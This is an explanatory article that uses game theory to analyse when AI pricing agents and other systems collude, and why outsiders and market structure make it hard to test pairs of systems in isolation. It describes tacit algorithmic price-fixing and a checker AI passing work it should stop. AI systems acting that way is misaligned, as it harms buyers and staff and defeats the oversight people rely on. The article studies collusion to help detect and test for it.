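# Collusion and coordination between AI systems when each pair's payoff depends on the other systems deployed

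## What collusion between two AI systems is, and why a third system matters

AI systems collude when, instead of following the rules or competing as they should, they coordinate in ways that benefit themselves, or the people and firms they act for, and harm others. Price-setting is the usual example. Some petrol stations and online shops set their prices with software that tracks and responds to rivals' prices. If two rivals' programs keep prices high, both sellers earn more and their customers pay the difference.

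Suppose a market has only two shops, and each uses a pricing agent, a program that sets its prices. Both agents keep prices high. A third shop then opens with its own pricing agent. The first two programs haven't changed, but they may no longer keep prices high. The new agent may undercut them both, match their price, or make it worthwhile for one of them to undercut the other.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe a similar case among firms run by people, in French mobile telephony. Before 2012, the three established operators, Orange, SFR and Bouygues, all held back from selling low-cost plans, which would have drawn customers away from their more expensive ones. When Free Mobile entered as a fourth operator, holding back meant losing customers to it, so the three launched cheap brands (Sosh, Red and B&You) to protect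 their market shares. One case does not show that entry always has this effect, since a newcomer can also join the existing arrangement.

### Basic terms

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on one another. A player is a decision maker who takes account of how players affect each other. Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, gives the example of the only two newspaper publishers in a city. They are players when they set their prices, but their readers are not, because each reader ignores his own effect on the publishers. A payoff is a number representing what a player, or the party it acts for, gains from an outcome. A pricing agent's payoff is the shop's profit.

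Calling a program a player does not imply that it has wishes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that it may be hard to speak of an intent to collude in basic systems such as trading algorithms.

The table below gives the payoffs of two shops, A and B, that each choose a high or a low price. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers come from the prisoners' dilemma in Aumann's *Lectures on Game Theory*, where the players are two suspects under questioning, but the same numbers fit two shops equally well.

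| | B: high price | B: low price |
|---|---|---|
| A: high price | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A: low price | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Two low prices are an equilibrium because a shop that raised its price alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Two high prices are not, because either shop could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by cutting its price. Aumann describes an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which neither side has a reason to break once it is made. He lists illegal collusion among the situations where this matters, since no court will enforce the agreement. In a single round, these shops could agree on high prices but could not rely on each other to keep them. Shops that meet repeatedly have more ways to enforce the agreement.

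A coalition is a group of players that act together, and a pair is a coalition of two. Shops A and B form a pair if they jointly keep to the high price. An outsider is a system in the same environment that does not belong to the coalition being discussed, such as the pricing agent of a third shop, C. Customers pay the higher price, but they are not outsiders because they are not players in the game.

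Collusion is explicit when the parties meet, write to each other or otherwise agree on what to do. In tacit collusion, each side only reacts to what the other does, without any message or agreement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives an example in which one firm's agent raises a price by a dollar, a rival firm's agent does the same instead of undercutting, and the first agent keeps raising the price. The distinction may be less clear with AI systems. Hammond and colleagues observe that two systems' decisions can also become correlated through a common cause, without communication.

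### Harmful collusion and wanted coordination

The owners of AI systems, and everyone else, often want those systems to coordinate. Two delivery robots coordinate when they give way to each other at a crossing to avoid a crash, and so do two software agents that split a programming job. Collusion differs from these cases first because it harms other people, as when the agents of competing shops keep a price high and buyers pay more.

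Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among systems that share a goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among systems whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation between systems in a setting where people did not want them to cooperate.

Collusion can harm people other than customers. Idowu and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2025 fine of 329 million euros against the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, partly for agreeing not to hire each other's employees, which works against the staff. A loss to someone else is not collusion by itself, since a shop that cuts its prices takes sales from its rivals through ordinary competition. The second half of the definition therefore requires the parties to depart from the rules or the competition that they ought to follow, a condition that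 Idowu and colleagues take from the economic literature on cartels.

Colluding systems need not be competitors. Several proposed AI safety methods have one system check another's work. If the checker passes work it should have stopped, the people who rely on the check can be harmed. Hammond and colleagues count this kind of cooperation as collusion even when the two systems' interests coincide and neither has an incentive to compete.

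In practice the boundary is hard to draw. Hammond and colleagues report research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017 on. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude at motorists' expense. The margins are better evidence that motorists paid more than of how the algorithms arrived at those prices. Idowu and colleagues call the general difficulty the boundary problem. An overseer needs to know what competitive behaviour would look like, and for new uses of AI there may be no such baseline. Punishing all coordination would also deter useful coordination.

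### The three-player majority game

The amount two players can earn together may not be enough to determine what they do, as a simple three-player game shows. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding work of game theory, introduced the game as a contest in which any two players who combine gain an advantage over the third. In Aumann's version, any two players who agree have 1 unit to share, a player alone gets 0, and all three together also have just 1 unit. The players could be three bidding agents, any two of which can secure a contract by working together.

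With v(S) for the total that a coalition S can obtain, the whole game is:

- v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = 1
- v(ABC) = 1

All three pairs are worth the same. Suppose A and B agree first and split the unit evenly. C then has nothing, so it can offer B a larger share, and B gains by accepting. That leaves A with nothing, and A can now offer C more than C gets from B. The table shows one such series of offers.

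| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pair up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C offers B 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A offers C 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B offers A 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

At each step, both members of the new pair do better than they did the step before, and the series can go on forever. No way of dividing the unit would stop it. A division is safe only if every pair already holds at least 1 unit between its members, because otherwise those two could leave and do better. So A's and B's shares must add up to at least 1, as must A's and C's, and B's and C's. Adding the three conditions counts each share twice, so twice the total must be at least 3 and the total at least 1.5, but only 1 unit exists. Game theorists call the set of safe divisions the core, and in this game the core is empty.

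If C is removed, A and B still have 1 unit to share if they agree and nothing if they do not. Aumann also analyzes this two-player bargaining game. Its core contains every possible division, from all for A to all for B, because neither player has another possible partner. With C present, no split is safe, even though A, B and their joint payoff of 1 are the same in both games.

An observer also cannot predict from the pair's payoff which pair will form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not expect theory to predict this, and instead looked for how the partners in each possible pair must divide their gain if neither is to desert. Their solution is a set of divisions. In its symmetric form, the set contains three even splits, with half each going to A and B, A and C, or B and C. If a pair divides the unit unevenly, the member with less than half can leave and share equally with the excluded player,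 and both gain. Accepting an offer of more than half is therefore risky. If B accepts 0.6 from C, C keeps only 0.4, so A can win C over with an even split, leaving B with nothing.

Alliances that did not form therefore affect how profit is divided in the one that did. von Neumann and Morgenstern write that these alliances have a "virtual" existence, and they describe a case in which one partner pays the other to stay. Suppose A and B together earn 10, of which the rules give 8 to A and 2 to B, while B and C together would earn 6, of which B would get 3. A does well to pay B slightly more than 1 extra, so that B earns more by staying than by joining C. The possibility of an alliance with C shifts about one unit of profit from A to B, although C does nothing and receives nothing.

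The same three-player game also has solutions that Aumann calls discriminatory, in which two players fix the third player's share at some amount below one half, possibly zero, and bargain only with each other over the rest. In the symmetric solution each partner can threaten to go to the third player, but in a discriminatory solution nobody makes that threat because all three accept that the third player is excluded from the bargaining. The same payoffs therefore allow quite different relations between the same two partners, depending on the conventions of the whole group.

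The game assumes that the members of a pair can divide their gain in any proportion and will keep their agreement, but competing pricing agents usually have no way to pay each other and no contract to rely on. The first assumption matters less than it may seem. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied three-player bargaining without payments between players and found that when the core is empty, only a coalition of two can form, though in a symmetric game this doesn't determine which two.

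### How the other systems reach into a pair

Collusion depends on more than the choice of partner. According to Idowu and colleagues, it thrives when a few actors meet repeatedly and can observe one another, the stakes are high and the mutual gains clear, barriers keep newcomers out, the colluders can detect and punish cheating, and outside monitoring is weak. Some of these conditions lie outside the colluders, so studying two pricing agents alone would not reveal how many other sellers there are, how easily new ones can enter, or how closely a regulator is watching.

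When shops A and B collude, an outsider C most directly affects how much they gain. If C sells at cost, A and B make few sales at a joint high price. Economists call the effect of outsiders' actions on a coalition's payoff an externality, and it can depend on how the outsiders group themselves as well as on what each of them does. The majority game deliberately excludes this effect by giving a pair 1 whatever the third player does.

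C can also affect whether a bargain between A and B holds. A shop that breaks the bargain may face price cuts from C as well as from its former partner, which makes cheating less attractive. But C's price changes may make it hard for A to detect whether B has cheated.

Other influences act before A and B meet in a given market. An owner chooses a pricing program because it earned well against the rivals at the time, and a program that learns from experience learns from the rivals it faced. If those rivals are replaced during training, the owner may end up with a program that behaves differently towards B.

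Lastly, the other systems affect what a monitor can infer from the evidence. Identical high prices at A and B look suspicious if C, which has the same supplier, charges much less, but they look less suspicious if C charges the same because the supplier has raised its price to all three. Idowu and colleagues add that systems with the same training data or similar design can behave similarly without any coordination, so a monitor may mistake that similarity for an agreement.

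### Why testing systems one at a time is not enough

Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They argue that several systems together may get around safeguards that hold for each one separately. They ask for tests of cooperative abilities and of collusion among several systems, for open-ended simulations, and for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments. Their case rested partly on prediction, and the foundation conceded in its February 2025 summary, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged.

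By August 2026 a government department was making a similar argument. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had commissioned the Gradient Institute to study AI agents that interact across organisations, and the study starts from the premise that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. One of its examples is collusion that nobody instructed. The study distinguishes three situations by who controls the agents. When a single organisation runs all the agents, it can inspect and stop any of them. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them controls the whole system. Open environments have no central authority.

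For shared environments, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a framework in which all participants hand over monitoring data. Overseers could then check all the agents for synchronised price changes or bids that reinforce each other, and halt trading when such a pattern appears. This would catch some problems that an audit of one agent misses, but only after deployment. Testing every combination beforehand is difficult because twenty systems make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers who cannot run them all need some reason to expect trouble from particular groups.

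## How outsiders change what a pair gains by colluding

Two sellers who profit from colluding when they are alone in a market can earn less by colluding than by competing once a third seller arrives. Economists know this from Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, one of the oldest models of competition. Firms in the model choose how much to produce, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

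### When sellers choose quantities

Suppose n firms sell the same product and production costs nothing. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus the total output. If the other firms produce Q in total, a firm that produces q earns q(1 − Q − q), which is largest when q = (1 − Q)/2. When all n firms follow this rule, each produces 1/(n+1), the price is also 1/(n+1), and each firm earns 1/(n+1)². No firm can then gain by changing only its own output, so these outputs are a Nash equilibrium.

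A pair that colludes perfectly chooses its total output as one firm would. Currarini and Marini (2013) note in their survey, *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, that a cartel with no cost savings has the same effect as a merger if its members can bind themselves to the agreement. The market then has n − 1 decision makers instead of n, and the pair's total profit changes from 2/(n+1)² to 1/n².

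| Firms in the market | Pair's joint payoff if it competes | Pair's joint payoff if it colludes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.040 |

Collusion pays only when the pair has the market to itself. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds worked out this result in a 1980 working paper, *Losses from Merger*, and drew attention to it in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983). They split the change in the pair's payoff into what the pair would gain if outsiders did not react and what it loses because outsiders do react.

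With three firms, each produces 0.25 and the price is 0.25. Suppose A and B begin to collude while C stays at 0.25. The pair does best by cutting its joint output from 0.5 to 0.375, which raises the price to 0.375 and the pair's profit from 0.125 to 0.141. But at the higher price, C can earn more by selling more. Once all three have adjusted, C produces 0.333, A and B together produce 0.333, and the price is 0.333. C's expansion lowers the pair's profit by 0.030 to 0.111, so the pair loses nearly twice the 0.016 it gained by cutting output.

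A and B would do no worse by acting together if they kept producing 0.5 between them, but Salant and colleagues point out that this would not be an equilibrium. As long as C produced 0.25, the pair would want to cut back. The loss therefore depends on the pair taking C's output as given and not anticipating C's reaction. A pair that could commit to its output first, and leave C to respond, would never lose. In the three-firm market it wouldn't gain either, because the best output to commit to is the 0.5 that A and B were already producing.

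C's payoff rises from 0.0625 to 0.111 even though C is not part of the agreement, and buyers pay a third more. Colluding can therefore harm buyers even when it leaves the colluders worse off.

Larger cartels have the same problem. Salant and colleagues prove that a coalition in this market loses unless it includes at least 80 percent of the firms, and four firms out of five exactly break even. In a market of twelve firms, the loss grows with each added member until the coalition has seven. These figures are for a very simple market with a linear demand curve and no cost savings from combining. But Salant and colleagues first found the effect outside this case, in a computer model of the world oil market in which extraction costs rose with output.

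In one version of the model, managers decide how much to produce, while executives, who know how the managers will behave, decide which plants to combine. The executives never form a coalition that loses money for everyone in it. An owner who picks a pricing program and leaves the decisions to it is in much the same position. If such owners expect a loss in a market of four, they will not set up a colluding pair there, though they might set up the same pair in a market of two.

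### Two pairs in one market

With four firms, the payoff to A and B also depends on whether C and D collude. A and B earn 0.080 when nobody colludes. If only A and B collude, their payoff falls to 0.0625. If C and D collude as well, the market has only two decision makers, and A and B earn 0.111.

Even so, A and B should not collude. If C and D collude but A and B do not, the market has three decision makers that each earn 0.0625, so A and B together earn 0.125. The table lists the joint payoff of A and B first and the joint payoff of C and D second.

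| | C and D collude | C and D compete |
|---|---|---|
| A and B collude | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.0625, 0.125 |
| A and B compete | 0.125, 0.0625 | 0.080, 0.080 |

This is the two shops' prisoners' dilemma with pairs as the players and "collude" in place of the high price, so each pair earns more by competing whatever the other does. When C and D collude, A and B earn 0.111 if they also collude and 0.125 if they compete. Both figures are above the 0.080 they earn when everyone competes, because C and D are colluding. A tester who ran A and B beside a colluding C and D and compared their 0.111 with 0.080 might wrongly attribute the gain to A and B's own collusion.

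### When sellers choose prices

Outsiders react differently when firms set prices and let customers decide how much to buy, as shops usually do. Take three shops that sell similar but not identical goods, which again cost nothing to make. Each shop sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus 0.25 times the sum of its rivals' prices, so it gains customers when its rivals raise their prices. When all three compete, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444, and A and B together earn 0.889.

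If A and B set their prices jointly, each takes into account that some of the customers it loses by raising its price will go to its partner. If C kept its price at 0.667, A and B would each charge 0.778 and together earn 0.907. But C responds to their higher prices by raising its own to 0.696, which sends some customers back to A and B. A and B end up charging 0.783 each and earning 0.919 together. C's reaction adds 0.011 to the pair's gain, whereas in the quantity market C's reaction turned the pair's gain into a loss.

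Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, show that when firms compete in prices (Bertrand competition), coalitions of every size gain, and larger ones gain more. They explain the contrast with competition in quantities by how outsiders typically respond. A firm usually raises its output when a rival cuts output, which undoes part of the cut, but it usually raises its price when a rival raises its price.

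When A and B collude, C's payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.484, which is more than the 0.459 that A and B each get. C benefits from their high prices without keeping its own price high for their sake. Economists call this free riding, and it has also appeared in pricing experiments with language models. If only two of the three shops collude, each shop would rather be the one left out.

### Which cartels survive free riding

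d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, recall a remark on this problem by the economist George Stigler. In his account, the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". If outsiders always earn more than members, it is hard to see why anyone would join a cartel or stay in one.

D'Aspremont and colleagues study a market of identical firms whose costs rise with output. Some firms form a cartel and set the price. The outsiders take that price as given and sell as much as is profitable, while the members hold back their output to keep the price up. An outsider therefore earns more than a member. But a member that leaves won't earn what outsiders earn now, because the smaller cartel will set a lower price.

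This leads to two conditions for a stable cartel:

- Internal stability: no member would earn more as an outsider to the cartel that remained after it left.
- External stability: no outsider would earn more as a member of the cartel that included it.

With a finite number of firms, some cartel always meets both conditions, and the proof gives a procedure for finding one. It starts with a cartel of a single firm, adds a member whenever an outsider would gain by joining, and stops when no outsider would. At that point no member would gain by leaving either, because leaving would restore the previous, smaller cartel, which the last entrant gained by joining.

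In one of their examples, buyers demand n(1 − price) in a market of n firms, and producing q costs a firm q²/2. With four firms, the formulas give these payoffs:

| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.167 | – |

Two firms gain by colluding, and a third then joins them because it earns 0.142 outside the cartel and would earn 0.145 inside. The fourth stays out because it earns 0.169 outside and would earn 0.167 inside. Three is the only stable cartel size here, and d'Aspremont and colleagues report that this remains true however many firms are added. The cartel affects the price less as the number of firms grows, raising it 16 percent above the competitive level with four firms and about 2 percent with ten. D'Aspremont and colleagues left open whether stable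 cartels also shrink relative to the market under other demand and cost conditions.

The same conditions give different results in the earlier markets. In the price example, C earns 0.484 as an outsider but would earn 0.5 if all three shops colluded, so it joins, and no shop then gains by leaving. In the quantity example with three firms, a full cartel would give each member 0.083, but a member that left would earn 0.111. *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986) shows that the full cartel in this market is unstable with three or more firms. The remaining pair is also unstable, since each member earns 0.056 and would earn 0.0625 by leaving.

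Free riding isn't universal, either. Posada found that when a cartel sets its prices first and the products differ, outsiders don't necessarily earn more than its members. To predict whether two sellers will collude, one therefore has to know how the outsiders compete and what each would earn by changing sides, as well as how many sellers there are and whether outsiders benefit.

### Payoffs that depend on how the others are grouped

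The stability conditions compare cartels of different sizes and assume that every outsider acts alone. But two or more outsiders can also collude with each other, as C and D did in the four-firm quantity market.

In the majority game from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, one number, v(AB), describes what the pair A and B can obtain. That is no longer enough if their payoff depends on whether C and D collude. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, generalised the theory to cover such cases. A partition is a way of dividing all the players into groups, with each player in exactly one group. A game in partition function form gives every coalition a payoff for each partition in which it can appear. Writing v(S, P) for the payoff of coalition S in partition P, the pair's two payoffs in the four-firm market are:

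- v(AB, {AB, C, D}) = 0.0625
- v(AB, {AB, CD}) = 0.111

In this market, when there are m coalitions, each earns 1/(m+1)², regardless of its size.

*The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2018) defines a game as having externalities exactly when some coalition's payoff differs between two partitions that both contain it. An externality is positive if a coalition gains when others merge and negative if it loses. Skibski and colleagues give a negative example in which smartphone makers ally behind a common operating system and win customers from rivals outside the alliance. The quantity market has positive externalities. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, proves that this holds even when the firms have different costs, provided that every group still finds it worthwhile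 to produce.

Chan also analyses a market with no externalities of this kind. The firms sell identical goods, have different costs and compete in prices, so the cheapest producer serves all the buyers at a price equal to the next firm's cost. Let the costs of A, B, C and D be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and let buyers demand 1 minus the price. If A and B collude, they can charge 0.2, the price at which C would start to sell, and earn 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Collusion between C and D doesn't change this profit, because C's cost limits the price either way.

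What A and B can earn still depends on which firms are present. If C left the market, they could charge 0.3 and earn 0.21. If D left as well, they could charge the monopoly price of 0.5 and earn 0.25. A partition function describes how a fixed set of players may regroup, and adding or removing a player creates a different game. A pair may therefore pass the test for externalities and still earn more or less when firms enter or leave the market. Predicting the behaviour of deployed systems from a test requires considering both how the players regroup and which players are present.

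### What a coalition expects the others to do

A firm considering leaving a cartel has to guess how the remaining firms will react. Economists have usually assumed one particular reaction. Currarini and Marini compare several such assumptions.

Under the alpha and beta assumptions, the outsiders do whatever hurts the departing coalition most, and the two differ in who moves first. Under the gamma assumption, the outsiders stop colluding and act alone. Currarini and Marini point out that this is the assumption behind the merger results of Salant and colleagues. Under the delta assumption, all the outsiders form a single coalition. In another version, the departing coalition chooses its output first and the outsiders respond.

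Suppose all four firms in the quantity market collude and share the monopoly payoff of 0.25 equally. The table shows the payoffs that firms can expect if they leave.

| Reaction of the remaining firms | One firm leaves | Two firms leave together |
|---|---|---|
| They flood the market (alpha, beta) | 0 | 0 |
| They split up and compete (gamma) | 0.040 | 0.0625 |
| They stay together (delta) | 0.111 | 0.111 |
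| Nobody leaves: equal share | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

A pair has no reason to leave under any of these assumptions. A single firm should leave if the other three will stay together and remain if they will split up, even though costs, demand and the firm itself are the same in both cases. Chan shows that this pattern is general in this kind of market. If those considering leaving expect the cartel to dissolve, its profits can always be divided so that nobody wants to leave. If they expect the rest to stay united, and there are more than two firms with nearly equal costs, no such division exists.

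Chan considers the most pessimistic assumption unreasonable because firms that flood a market to punish a deserter also ruin themselves. Neither gamma nor delta is obviously right, since after a desertion the remaining members may struggle to rebuild the cartel (gamma) or may easily carry on without the deserter (delta).

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, replace the single assumption with a probability for each way the outsiders might group themselves. A coalition uses these probabilities to compute its expected payoff from leaving. Gamma and delta are the extreme cases in which one grouping has probability 1. In the four-firm example, suppose a firm believes that if it leaves, the other three will either all stay together or all split up. It should remain in the cartel if it thinks the chance that they stay together is below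 about 32 percent. With three firms the limit is 43 percent, so a firm in the larger cartel has to be more confident that its exit would make the others split up for staying to be worthwhile.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove a related result for games with positive externalities in which coalitions of equal size have equal payoffs. An equal division among all the players is safe from desertion if two conditions hold. First, as the number of players grows, coalitions must give less weight to the chance that outsiders gather into a few large groups. The reasoning is that a large number of outsiders would have trouble coordinating. Second, in the three-player game, a lone deserter must think it unlikely enough that the other two will unite. The theorem shows what follows from these beliefs, but it offers no evidence on whether firms or AI systems hold them.

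The beliefs do not have to be correct. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that players may rely on rules of thumb because the number of possible groupings soon becomes too large to examine. A system might therefore leave or stay in a cartel because of a mistaken forecast about the others. Systems need similar forecasts when they choose partners.

### When a pair can be studied alone

A pair would be much easier to study if each system's payoff were just a sum of separate amounts, one from each of the others. Games with this property are called polymatrix games, and *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013) traces them to work by Janovskaja in 1968. *Social Network Games* (2012) gives the formula. If sᵢ is the action of player i, its payoff is

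pᵢ(s) = Σ aᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all other players j.

Each term aᵢⱼ depends only on the actions of i and j, so j's effect on i is the same whatever everyone else does.

This isn't enough to isolate a pair. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) defines the game so that a player must use the same action with every neighbour, and *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) likewise has each player pick one strategy and play it in all of its two-player games. So if C gives A a reason to change its action, A's action towards B changes too, which affects B.

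Suppose the three shops from the price example serve three towns, with A and B in one, A and C in another, and B and C in the third. In each town, a shop sells 0.5 minus half its own price plus a quarter of its rival's price. If each shop must charge the same price in both its towns, its total sales equal the demand used earlier, 1 minus its own price plus 0.25 times the sum of its rivals' prices. Each shop's payoff is a sum over pairs, but C still affects what A and B gain by colluding, because they cannot raise their prices in the town they share without also raising them in the towns where they face C.

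If each shop can set a separate price in each town, A and B can charge 1 in their shared town and keep the competitive price of 0.667 in the others.

| | A and B together | C |
|---|---|---|
| All compete | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| A and B collude, one price everywhere | 0.919 | 0.484 |
| A and B collude, a separate price in each town | 0.944 | 0.444 |

With separate prices, collusion adds 0.056 to the pair's payoff whatever C does, and C no longer benefits from it. A tester could therefore measure the pair's gain correctly by examining only A and B in their shared town.

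The majority game has the same structure if partners always split their unit evenly. Each player names one partner, and two players who name each other get half a unit each. A's payoff is the sum of a term for B and a term for C, but A can name only one of them. C can therefore draw A away from B without changing what A and B earn as a pair. If A could form a separate partnership with each, B and C would no longer compete for A.

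Even when A can act separately toward B and C, its gain from colluding with one can depend on whether it colludes with the other. Suppose A faces B in one town and C in another, sets its price independently in each, and earns 1 from colluding in either. A regulator investigates A only if its prices are high in both towns, and an investigation costs A 1.5. If A competes with C, colluding with B earns it 1. If A already colludes with C, colluding with B leaves it 0.5 worse off. A test with B alone would show the gain but not the loss.

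A pair is isolated from the other systems only if payoffs are separable and each system chooses a separate action for each partner. Under these two conditions, a single round of play splits into independent two-player games. When systems meet repeatedly, their strategies for each partner must also be separate, because A could otherwise base its action towards B on what C did in the previous round.

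Separable payoffs reduce the number of measurements needed, even without separate actions. For twenty systems, 190 tables, one for each pair, would describe every system's payoff in every situation, so nobody would have to measure groups of three or more. Predicting what the twenty systems would do can still be hard. *Social Network Games* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a polymatrix game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

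Some markets allow another simplification. In the quantity example, A and B need to know only the outsiders' total output, not each one's output. *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct‐Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke, 2025) uses a model of price competition with a similar property, in which rivals' prices affect a firm only through a single number. A tester could replace all the outsiders with that number, as long as the number changes in response to what the pair does. In the three-firm market, the colluding pair appears to gain 0.016 if C's output is held at 0.25, but it loses 0.014 when C can respond.

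A deployed agent that negotiates with each supplier separately can almost be tested one pair at a time, provided that its contracts do not draw on a common budget. This does not work for a pricing agent that posts one public price for all customers, because all of the shop's rivals respond to that price.

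## Which pairs form when every pairing affects the others

Agents that choose their own partners may never settle on a pair, even when no pair's payoff depends on what the others do. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley gave the standard example in 1962, in what economists now call the roommates problem. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can form one pair, and the agent left over works alone. The table shows what the agent in each row earns with each partner.

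| | With A | With B | With C | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | – | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | – | 0 |

If A and B pair up, B earns 2 but would earn 3 with C, and C earns nothing but would earn 2 with B. B and C are a blocking pair, two players who would both rather be with each other than stay as they are. Once they pair up, A is alone, and C can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by leaving B for A. That leaves B alone, but A prefers B to C, so A goes back to B and the cycle starts again.

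In the majority game, new offers broke up each pair. Here no agent makes an offer, and each partner's payoff within a pair is fixed. A test of A and B alone would show that both gain from the partnership but would not reveal that B would leave for C. Gale and Shapley's version has a fourth person whom the other three all rank last. Everyone can then have a partner, but still no arrangement is stable.

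### Two-sided markets

This cycle cannot occur when the agents fall into two groups, such as shops and suppliers, and every pair takes one member from each. A matching is a list of who is with whom. It is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be alone. Gale and Shapley proved that a two-sided market without externalities always has a stable matching, and gave a procedure for finding one.

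Each shop proposes to the supplier it likes best. Each supplier keeps the best proposal it has received and rejects the rest. The rejected shops then propose to their next choices, and this continues until there are no more rejections. A supplier drops a shop only for one it prefers, so any supplier that a shop prefers to its final match has already rejected it for a better partner and won't take it back. *Two-Sided Matching with Externalities* (Bando, Kawasaki and Muto, 2016), a survey, points out that externalities undermine this reasoning, because a supplier may want a rejected shop back once the other matches have changed.

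The two-sided model fits a supply contract but not price fixing among shops, because any two shops can collude. The roommates cycle therefore remains possible in price fixing.

A pair's payoff may also depend on how its members behave once paired. In *Stable Matching Games*, Garrido-Lucero and Laraki (2020) have each pair play its own game, and they prove that stable matchings still exist under standard conditions. In one of their examples, two players earn 1 each alone, 2 each if they pair up and cooperate, and −1 each if they pair up and both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Because of this temptation to cheat, the players cannot rely on cooperation unless they can commit to it, and no Nash equilibrium of their game gives both of them more than they earn alone. With a binding contract, they pair up and cooperate. The existence results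 depend on each pair's payoff coming only from its own game.

### When a pair has to forecast

Suppose two shops, A1 and A2, can pair up with two suppliers, B1 and B2. An agent without a partner earns 0. What a paired agent earns depends on which other pair forms, so the game needs the partition function form described earlier.

| Pairs that form | Each paired agent earns |
|---|---|
| A1 with B1, and A2 with B2 | 2 |
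| A1 with B2, and A2 with B1 | 1 |
| Only one pair, whichever it is | 3 |

At first A1 is paired with B1 and A2 with B2, so each earns 2. If A1 and B2 leave to pair up, they each earn 3 if A2 and B1 stay alone, but only 1 if A2 and B1 also pair up. Whether A1 and B2 leave therefore depends on what they expect the other two to do. If they go by expected payoff, they should leave when they think the chance that the other two stay alone is above one half.

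The most common assumption in this literature is that when two systems leave their partners to pair up, nobody reacts, so the former partners stay alone and all other pairs stay together. Bando and colleagues say this assumption is popular because it is easy to interpret and resembles Nash equilibrium, where a player also takes the others' choices as given. Under it, A1 and B2 each expect to earn 3 together, so they leave their partners. But A2 and B1 can then earn 1 instead of 0 by pairing up, which leaves everyone with 1. A1 and B1 now expect 3 from getting back together, and once they do, A2 and B2 also reunite. All four earn 2 again, and A1 and B2 again have reason to leave.

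No matching in this market is stable if agents expect no reaction. The market is two-sided, so Gale and Shapley's theorem would guarantee a stable matching if there were no externalities.

| What A1 and B2 expect A2 and B1 to do | Expected payoff of each | Do they leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever suits A1 and B2 best | 3 | Yes |
| Stay alone (no reaction) | 3 | Yes |
| Whatever hurts A1 and B2 most | 1 | No |
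| Act in their own interest, and so pair up | 1 | No |

### Cautious forecasts

Sasaki and Toda began the study of matching with externalities in a 1986 working paper, which compared optimistic, no-reaction and worst-case forecasts of how others will react. According to Bando and colleagues, they found that any matching that is stable when agents are optimistic is also stable when they expect no reaction, and any matching that is stable when they expect no reaction is also stable when they expect the worst. Of the three forecasts, only the worst-case one guarantees a stable matching in every market.

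The proof turns the market into one without externalities. Each agent ranks its possible partners by its worst possible payoff with each. In the example, A1 earns at worst 2 with B1 and 1 with B2, so it ranks B1 first. Every agent in the example ranks its original partner first. Gale and Shapley's procedure then returns the original pairs, which are the only stable matching under worst-case forecasts.

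Cautious pairs can stay in a matching even when every agent would be better off in another. Bando and colleagues give an example with two agents on each side of the market. Sasaki and Toda showed that there is always at least one cautiously stable matching without this problem, but nothing ensures that the agents will reach it.

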